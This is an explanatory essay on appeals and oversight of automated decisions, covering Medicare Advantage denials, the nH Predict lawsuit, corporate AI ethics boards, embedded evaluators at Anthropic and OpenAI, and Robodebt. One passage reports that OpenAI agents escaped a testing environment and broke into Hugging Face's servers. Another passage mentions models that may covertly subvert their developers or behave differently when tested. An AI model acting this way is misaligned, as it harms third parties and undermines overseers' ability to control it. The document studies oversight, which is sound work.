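The best-known appeal figures in this field come from US health insurance. Medicare is the public insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, and Medicare Advantage is its privately run version. Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it.

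KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses data that insurers report to the federal government. In 2024 insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%). Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of these denials (11.5%), and insurers fully or partly overturned about 380,000 of the appealed denials (80.7%). About 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

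These figures cover all denials, whether or not an algorithm played a part, so they do not measure how often algorithms go wrong. They also cover appeals to the insurer itself, which is the third stage, not the fourth. KFF, a health policy research organisation, adds that some requests may have lacked the right documents at first. The insurer could then reasonably refuse the original request and approve the completed one.

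### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so the 80.7% may overstate the share of all denials that insurers get wrong.

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly. Of the people wrongly denied, 30% appeal, compared with 1% of the rest. A perfect tribunal then hears the appeals:

| | Wrong denials | Right denials | Total |
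|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Appeals | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| Reversals | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Denials that stand | 70 | 900 | 970 |

The tribunal reversed the decision in 30 of 39 appeals, or 77%, but the error rate is only 10%. Although the tribunal made no mistakes, 70 wrong denials stand because nobody appealed against them.

More generally, if *w* is the share of denials that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly denied people who appeal and *b* the share of everyone else who appeals, a perfect tribunal's reversal rate is:

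reversal rate = wa ÷ (wa + (1 − w)b)

Different error rates can therefore produce the same reversal rate. If 300 of the 1,000 denials were wrong but only 10% of the people wrongly denied appealed, along with nine of the other 700, the tribunal would again reverse 30 of 39 denials. This insurer would make three times as many mistakes, and appeals would not correct 270 of them.

The Medicare figures are consistent with a similarly wide range of error rates. About 9% of all denials were reversed. If insurers decided every appeal correctly, and every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 9% of denials were wrong. Nobody reviewed the 88.5% that were unchallenged, so the true share could in principle be as high as 98%. Comparisons between insurers are just as uncertain. Centene overturned 95.5% of appealed denials and Kaiser 51.0%, but Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6% of denials, and the two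 groups of appellants may have had very different cases.

As with rejected job applications, independently checking a random sample of unappealed denials would narrow the range. In the first example, a sample of 200 would contain about 14 wrong denials, enough to show that the tribunal was missing many errors.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, owns nH Predict, an algorithm that predicts how much care patients will need after a hospital stay. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued. They allege that the algorithm overrode doctors' decisions and that the company used it to deny care wrongfully, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, by the trade publication Becker's.

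UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum said the tool is a guide for planning care, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The dispute, like those over Article 22, is about the role of human judgement.

The news site STAT had reported on internal documents that allegedly showed managers wanted staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff had almost no room to disagree with the tool if managers applied the target to each patient, but they had more if it was an average across many patients.

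The families have had to go to court to find out how the company used the tool. A judge refused UnitedHealth's request to split the exchange of evidence into two phases. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* granted all or part of six of the seven categories of documents the families sought, according to Becker's. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, took this as a sign that courts may force insurers to disclose how such tools work.

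No court has decided whether nH Predict caused wrongful denials. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) postponed the deadlines for deciding whether the families can represent other patients. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August, nearly three years after the suit began, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. The lawsuit may produce compensation or change the company's conduct, but it cannot replace a quick appeal for a patient who needs rehabilitation this month.

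### Can appeals fix the system?

Individual appeals put the work on people the decision may already have harmed. To appeal an insurer's denial, someone recovering from a stroke has to read it, collect medical records and meet a deadline, while the insurer has staff who do this every day. Language can be another barrier. Appeals Centre Europe reviews content in most EU languages, but users must fill in its forms in one of seven. A successful appeal may also correct only one decision, without fixing the software that produced the error.

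One answer is to review every denial without waiting for an appeal. In the example of 1,000 denials, suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns 4% of the right ones. Universal review would correct 60 mistakes, twice as many as the appeals did, but it would take 1,000 reviews instead of 39 and wrongly reverse 36 correct denials. Appeals correct far more mistakes per review because people with good cases tend to be the ones who appeal, and they can supply evidence that the file lacks. Universal review makes most sense where mistakes are very harmful or few people are able to appeal.

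BEUC proposes a cheaper measure. It wants deployers of high-risk systems to explain significant decisions automatically, without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to explain one. If this raised the appeal rate from 30% to 60% among wrongly denied people and from 1% to 5% among correctly denied people, the tribunal would reverse 60 of 105 appeals. It would correct twice as many mistakes as before, but the reversal rate would fall from 77% to 57%. An organisation that judged its appeals system by the reversal rate could easily mistake this improvement for a decline.

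A group can bring a complaint on behalf of many people. A French human rights group brought the complaint that led to Uber's fine, so drivers did not each have to investigate the software. A group can also pay for an expert and show that the same fault harmed many people. But it needs a legal route, and Colorado's new law gives people no right to sue, individually or as a group. Group litigation can also be slow, as it was in the nH Predict case.

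The most useful response is to look for patterns in reversals, as with overrides. Suppose that 60 of the 100 wrong denials come from one fault, such as software that misreads a common type of medical record. If the people affected appeal at the usual rate of 30%, the fault will account for 18 of the 30 reversals. Somebody who reads the reasons for those reversals could find the fault, correct it and reopen the other 42 cases. The appeals would then lead to 72 corrections instead of 30, most of them for people who never appealed.

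Eder and colleagues argue that platforms could use outside rulings to adjust automated systems and retrain moderators. Platforms have some incentive to do so because they pay for each dispute. But they can learn only from rulings that examine the content, and 72% of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions were defaults. A default decision records that the platform did not cooperate and does not explain why its software removed a post.

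## Oversight boards, resident assessors and regulators

If a single fault causes most successful appeals, someone has to identify it by reviewing why those appeals succeeded, then get it fixed. Organisations often give this kind of work to an oversight body.

Suppose the employer in the hiring example sets up an AI ethics panel. The panel's influence depends largely on who appoints and pays its members, what they may see, whether they can block a decision or publish freely, and what follows from their findings. A weakness in one of these can cancel a strength in another. A panel can't use a veto well if it sees only the vendor's marketing material, and a panel with full access but no right to publish has to rely on the employer to listen. If the employer can dissolve the panel at any time, it can take away all these powers at once.

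### Boards that organisations create to watch themselves

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on matters such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. The staff pressure led Google to dissolve the whole council on 4 April, before it had met or had a chance to influence any of the company's decisions.

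Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell the technology on its cameras for the time being. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced a plan to put Taser drones in schools, which went well beyond the trial the board had rejected.

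Axon paused the project after a public outcry, but nine members, a majority of the board, resigned the following day because they no longer trusted the company to be a responsible partner. The restraint on face recognition lasted longer, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare people's faces with a watch list.

A public body can also set up a committee to scrutinise its own work. The police and crime commissioner for the West Midlands, an elected official who oversees the region's police force, set up a data ethics committee with the force in 2019. The committee examines proposals from the force's data laboratory and publishes its minutes and advice, but the chief constable makes the final decision.

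In 2020 the committee considered a tool meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. Its developers had reported accuracy of up to 75%, but then found a coding error themselves, and the corrected figure for the West Midlands was below 20%. The committee unanimously refused to support further work, and development of the tool in that form stopped. Outsiders can use the committee's papers to compare its advice with what the police did next, which is rarely possible with a company's board. The committee's future is uncertain, because the government announced in November 2025 that it would abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028.

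Meta's Oversight Board has a stronger formal position than any of these. It reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Meta's platforms, and has taken cases since 2020. Meta funds it through a trust, which it started with $130 million that it cannot simply take back. Meta chose the first co-chairs and helped them choose the other early members, but the board and its trustees now handle appointments. Meta must comply with the board's rulings on posts unless that would break the law, but it only has to reply to the board's policy recommendations.

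Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions in very few cases. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals and decided just over 50. Its recommendations have a wider effect. In December 2025 the board reported that Meta had implemented 75% of the more than 300 it had made. That percentage is a weak measure of influence, because a clearer notice to users counts as much as a change to the rules on political speech.

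Meta also controls much of what the board learns and when. In 2021 the board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a programme that gave prominent users' posts extra review before removal. Although the board can overrule Meta on individual posts, the company can change the rules for billions of posts without consulting the board. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily.

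### The trust at Anthropic and the committee at OpenAI

Two of the leading AI developers have given internal bodies more power on paper. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created a Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Its trustees own no shares in the company, but a special class of stock lets them elect one director at first and eventually a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors.

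Anthropic's trust can't stop the release of a model, but it can choose directors who could stop one or replace the chief executive. Its known appointments include the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but these don't show that the directors decided anything differently. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. This protects the company from a trust that behaves badly, but shareholders could also use it to remove one that is doing its job.

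OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power, since it can delay a model's release until the company has dealt with a safety concern. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

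In November 2025 the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one. He declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential. Even an unused veto can influence staff, who may fix a problem to avoid a delay. But outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has stopped any dangerous releases or approved every release.

### Why assessors moved in

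In autumn 2026 some developers began to admit resident assessors, outside experts who work inside a company for weeks or months. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before public release. Such tests can miss harm that a model causes while staff are using it internally, long before release. They also reveal little about the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

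In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

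Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six evaluators from METR, a non-profit that assesses the most capable AI models, received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require the evaluators to remove certain sensitive findings.

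Anthropic gives a reasonable argument for this design. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but some evidence about its safety could help malicious people or competitors. Trusted outsiders can read that evidence and publish their conclusions. The public has to trust the evaluators' judgement about evidence it can't inspect, so their expertise and independence matter a great deal. Anthropic lists both as requirements, and says evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess.

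### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published its first large assessment under these conditions, examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build better models could develop AI faster than its own safeguards, or anyone else's, can keep up.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis.

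The main measurement was a capability index that combines many tests. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Progress relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
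| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. METR also guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times its old level. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop a further speed-up.

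Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

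Earlier in the year, METR had run a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The two projects had different subjects, so the comparison is loose. Still, deeper access probably produces more evidence that a company wants to keep secret, and readers then have to take more on trust.

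Access was most clearly useful with a second document, Anthropic's August risk report on its models, which METR read in both its public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was also just under two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

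The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but the factor of two affected how Anthropic described its position. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time. People who read only the public version would not have known how close Anthropic thought it was to the threshold.

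Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, soon asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the redacted material. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is strong, because Anthropic says it fears other developers would learn from the material, and a confidential copy need not reach them. The company might answer that every additional reader increases the chance of a leak. Commons committees have a formal power to send for papers, but it is hard to enforce, particularly against a company based abroad.

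### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own task:

- Apollo Research is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, in training, in tests and in internal use.
- METR is to study misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and then probably test its monitoring.
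- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

Goodfire differs from the others because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, though useful work.

Apollo Research has placed six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It is testing four claims, including that training does not reward subversion and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion that occurred. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish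 what employees tell the assessors only if OpenAI formally attests to it or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, the assessors can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits their conclusions.

The fullest published terms for resident assessors are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the pilot's staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They must ask OpenAI for any further access and will publish which requests it granted and refused.

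Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. The argument for resident assessors is strongest for these models, since Apollo Research's main point was that serious risks can arise in internal use before release. The terms partly make up for this restriction by giving the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release, the complete findings, unedited by the company's management or lawyers. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The public does not yet know whether the findings will lead to any action.

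Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI has therefore fallen short of Altman's pledge, though he welcomes its choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced it to admit them. A larger assessment is supposed to follow in early 2027, but OpenAI and Transluce have not settled the details.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Resident assessors rely on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, five weeks before these agreements, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of why.

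OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it gave no further details.

Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI open to monitoring. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warned that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

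Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule on confidential information while trying to help an investigator, and a company can enforce a reasonable rule more harshly against people who embarrass it. Deciding between them would require the policy, the messages and a record of how OpenAI treated similar breaches, none of which is public. Whichever account is right, an employee who hears that a colleague lost a job over contact with METR may well say less to the next assessor. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing rules on what staff may tell assessors and letting someone outside management judge alleged breaches.

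### What regulators can do that assessors cannot

A regulator can act without a company's consent. The Dutch data protection authority did not need Uber's agreement to investigate it, fine it €825 million and publish the decision. The AI Act gives the European Commission comparable powers over the providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission can demand documents, carry out its own evaluations, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic could refuse Byrne's request by letter, but it could be fined for refusing a lawful demand from the Commission.

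But regulators also need staff who know how to use their powers. The New York City department that enforces Local Law 144 told the council in 2025 that it lacked expertise in AI. Regulators can also be slow. The Dutch fine came four years after the conduct it punished had ended, and a developer might release several generations of models in that time.

Government is not necessarily better at overseeing itself. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audited how New York City's own agencies governed AI, using a sample that included the police, the schools and children's services. He found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" and made recommendations. In August 2026 his office reported on what had happened since. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* gives the results, which describe the position in April:

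| Subject | Progress | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Definitions of AI, preliminary guidance on generative AI, a steering committee | Consistent rules across the city |
| List of AI tools | Agencies report their own tools | A complete inventory |
| Risk assessment | A process has begun | A requirement to use it |
| Complaints | A planned office is to create a process | A formal route for the public |

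After three years, the city had only partly carried out the recommendations. Its technology office pointed out that its annual report in March listed a record number of algorithmic tools. The longer list is an improvement, but as long as agencies decide what to report, the city cannot tell what share of the tools it covers.

The city council passed laws in 2025 that require an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and set up a complaints process. The office was due by June 2026. City Hall said in the summer that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six posts, but it had announced nothing more by the time of the audit. With six people to cover every agency in a city of more than eight million, the office will need to choose carefully which tools to examine, and the missing inventory will make that harder.

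DiNapoli's office can audit the city but cannot give it orders. It has a legal right to examine the city's records, and it returned after three years to check. A company that admits assessors for six weeks has not committed to giving them similar access or letting them return.

The table sets these bodies side by side:

| Body | Appointed by | Paid by | May see | Can block a decision? | Can publish? | What follows |
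|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council, 2019 | Google | Google | What Google chose to show | No | Google planned a summary | Nothing, as it never met |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Axon | Products Axon brought to it | No | Yes | Axon decided |
| West Midlands committee | Commissioner and police | Public funds | Projects the force submits | No | Yes | Chief constable decides |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Board and its trustees | Trust funded by Meta | Case files and Meta's answers | Only on single posts | Yes | Meta complies on the post and replies on policy |
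| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees | Trustees hold no shares | Notice of major corporate changes | Not directly | Not its main role | It can change directors |
| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI | Safety evidence, including Transluce's full findings | Yes, it can delay a release | Proceedings are confidential | OpenAI must resolve the concern first |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | No fee from Anthropic | Much of what employees see | No | Yes, after redactions | Anthropic decides |
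| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with OpenAI's approval | No fee from OpenAI | Selected models and tests | No | Yes, after redactions, but not on internal-only models | Report goes to the safety committee |
| Dutch data protection authority | Government | Public funds | What it can legally demand | Yes | Yes, within the law | Orders and fines, subject to the courts |

None of the bodies in the table has both an insider's access and a regulator's powers. OpenAI's committee comes closest, but its members work in private for the organisation they oversee.

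### Evidence that a body changed a decision

To show that an oversight body made a difference, one would want a record of what the organisation intended to do, what the body said and what the organisation then did. Even with a complete record, something else may have caused the change.

Meta's board provides the clearest evidence of influence. When it overturns Meta's decision to remove a post, the ruling is public and the post goes back up. The influence of Axon's board on the company's drone project is harder to judge. The board's formal vote against a smaller version did not stop Axon from announcing a larger one. Axon paused the project only after widespread criticism, and the board members' objections probably added to the pressure. Axon's 2019 decision on face recognition is better evidence of influence, although the company may also have had commercial reasons to wait.

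METR (2026) reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR judged that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. It criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR then updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

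METR's review was useful, but it changed only a document. Anthropic had already released the main model concerned, Claude Opus 4.6, and METR eventually agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that appeared after the release. The review therefore doesn't show what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

Assessors can influence a company and have nothing to report, because the company may drop a bad idea knowing that they would see it. For the same reason, the share of proposals that a body rejects is as hard to interpret as an override rate. The employer's ethics panel might approve nearly everything because the employer had already dropped its worst ideas. The employer could make the panel easier to judge by recording each proposal as it stood before review, the panel's advice, the final version and the reasons for any difference.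 The West Midlands committee's published papers already provide part of such a record. AI developers could keep a confidential version and let a regulator read it.

### Are voluntary bodies worth having?

Critics of voluntary oversight think it lasts only while it is convenient. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. On the first point, Gyges cites METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable personal ties to a client would have to step aside.

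The history of company boards gives this view some support. Google abandoned its council within nine days, and Axon ignored its board when the advice mattered most. The comparison with banking also makes the new arrangements look more independent than they are, because Anthropic could end METR's access, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

Anthropic let METR publish its November findings, which criticized the company's own risk report. But the findings were not very inconvenient because, as Brinsa points out, Amodei had already named AI's growing role in building new AI as his first concern in September, when he called on the industry to slow down. A finding that contradicted the company's public position, or held up a profitable release, would be a harder test of whether it lets assessors publish criticism.

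Defenders reply that resident assessors see things that regulators cannot, at least for now. METR compared a private report with its public version, and the Transluce team will read the unedited reasoning of a model that the public has never used. A regulator could have the legal right to do both but lack staff who can understand the results. If outside review had waited for a government to hire those people, everyone outside Anthropic would have had only the words "not yet by a factor of 2".

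Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that resident assessments "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The warning is more persuasive because Apollo Research stands to benefit from the growth of this work.

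These arrangements are fragile, as the critics say, which is a reason to secure them in law rather than do without them. A statute could give qualified assessors a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw, and require them to send unredacted findings to a regulator. It could also have the regulator assign the assessors and pay them from a common fund, as in the Gujarat experiment with factory auditors. The regulator would need enough experts to read the findings and act on them, though fewer than it would need to do all the assessments itself.

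Until then, the best evidence will come from what companies do after an unwelcome report. Transluce expects to finish its pilot in January 2027, and it and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to broaden access afterwards. If Transluce's report is critical and OpenAI still broadens access, that would be some evidence against the claim that voluntary oversight ends when it becomes inconvenient.

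## How the mechanisms failed together in Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

Legal powers make oversight harder to withdraw, but the oversight can still fail. In the 2010s, Australia and the Netherlands each wrongly demanded money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. In both countries, people could appeal to an independent body, and an ombudsman could investigate. The demands still went on for years, largely because each mechanism relied on another that had already failed.

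Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019, compared two sets of records and did some division, without using AI. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee chapter, points out that automated decisions are older than AI and raise many of the same concerns about error, transparency and accountability. Robodebt is also a useful test because it was so simple. Anyone with a year's payslips could have checked the arithmetic by hand, yet the scheme took four years to stop. Reviewers and judges would find a faulty AI model harder to check.

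### How averaging produced false debts

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that people get help when they need it. Recipients declared their earnings every fortnight to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. The tax office knew what employers had paid, but often only as a total for the year. Robodebt divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the recipient had declared.

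Suppose a woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly declares that she has no income while on benefits. To keep the sums simple, assume that the full benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150. Her $19,500 of wages, spread over 26 fortnights, comes to $750:

| While she is on benefits | What happened | What the system assumed |
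|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $750 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $500 | $200 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | $500 | $500 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $3,900 |

The system would bill someone who owed nothing for $3,900, and could add a 10% penalty of $390. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on the method for the public inquiry into Robodebt, notes in an Austaxpolicy article that averaging suits students especially badly because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

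### Taking staff out and leaving the proof to recipients

That inquiry was the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that the department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, made the employer supply exact pay records.

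Under Robodebt, a mismatch created a debt unless the recipient disproved it. The expected savings depended on using few staff, so the department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week, the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

Recipients had to prove what they had earned up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had closed. Other people never saw the letter because it went to an old address, and the system counted their failure to reply against them. The department had good reason to expect that many people wouldn't reply, since only about 40% had made contact in its 2015 pilots.

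Some people confirmed their yearly total online because it was correct, not knowing that the system would average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online process, had debts based on averaging. The recipient had in effect become the only human in the loop, but the debt notice did not explain the calculation.

### The legal advice that Cabinet did not see

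In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. Ministers received advice in a February 2015 briefing that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, agreed that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes.

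Within two weeks, officials drafted a version for Cabinet that did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. Cabinet's spending committee approved it on 25 March. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the committee worked mainly from short summaries, and this proposal was one of 51 from a single portfolio. The commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff by telling them the scheme would not use averaging. It concluded that independent legal advice would very likely have stopped the committee from approving the scheme without a change in the law.

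A better trial might also have exposed the fault. The department ran pilots, but launched the full online system without properly evaluating those pilots or testing its screens with recipients. Amsterdam's pilot of its welfare-fraud model worked better because the city measured the results and was prepared to stop.

### Tribunal rulings that changed one debt at a time

People who disputed a debt could ask the department to review it and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The minister Bill Shorten told Parliament that from 2016 the tribunal had made a series of decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging (*Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful.

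The department followed the tribunal's order in each case but kept averaging other recipients' income. It had a legal duty to take relevant rulings into account. Its arrangements also required it to refer rulings on important legal points to Social Services, which could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal. An appeal might have settled the legal question, though perhaps against the government. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning that people with the same kind of debt had won.

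The rulings did not reliably reach the department's own reviewers either. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews, admitted to the inquiry that she had never read a 2017 decision from the next stage of appeal that the debts were unenforceable.

Carney lost his place on the tribunal later in 2017, when his contract came up for renewal, and the government never gave him a reason. Crikey treats his departure and that of a colleague who had also found flaws as payback. The timing is suspicious but does not prove it. In the same budget that introduced Robodebt, the government had also stopped funding the Administrative Review Council, a body of senior officials and legal experts that monitored the appeals system.

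One ruling finally reached Social Services in mid-2018. The department asked the law firm Clayton Utz for an opinion, and the firm's draft that August advised that averaging was not permissible. Nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised.

### The ombudsman's investigation

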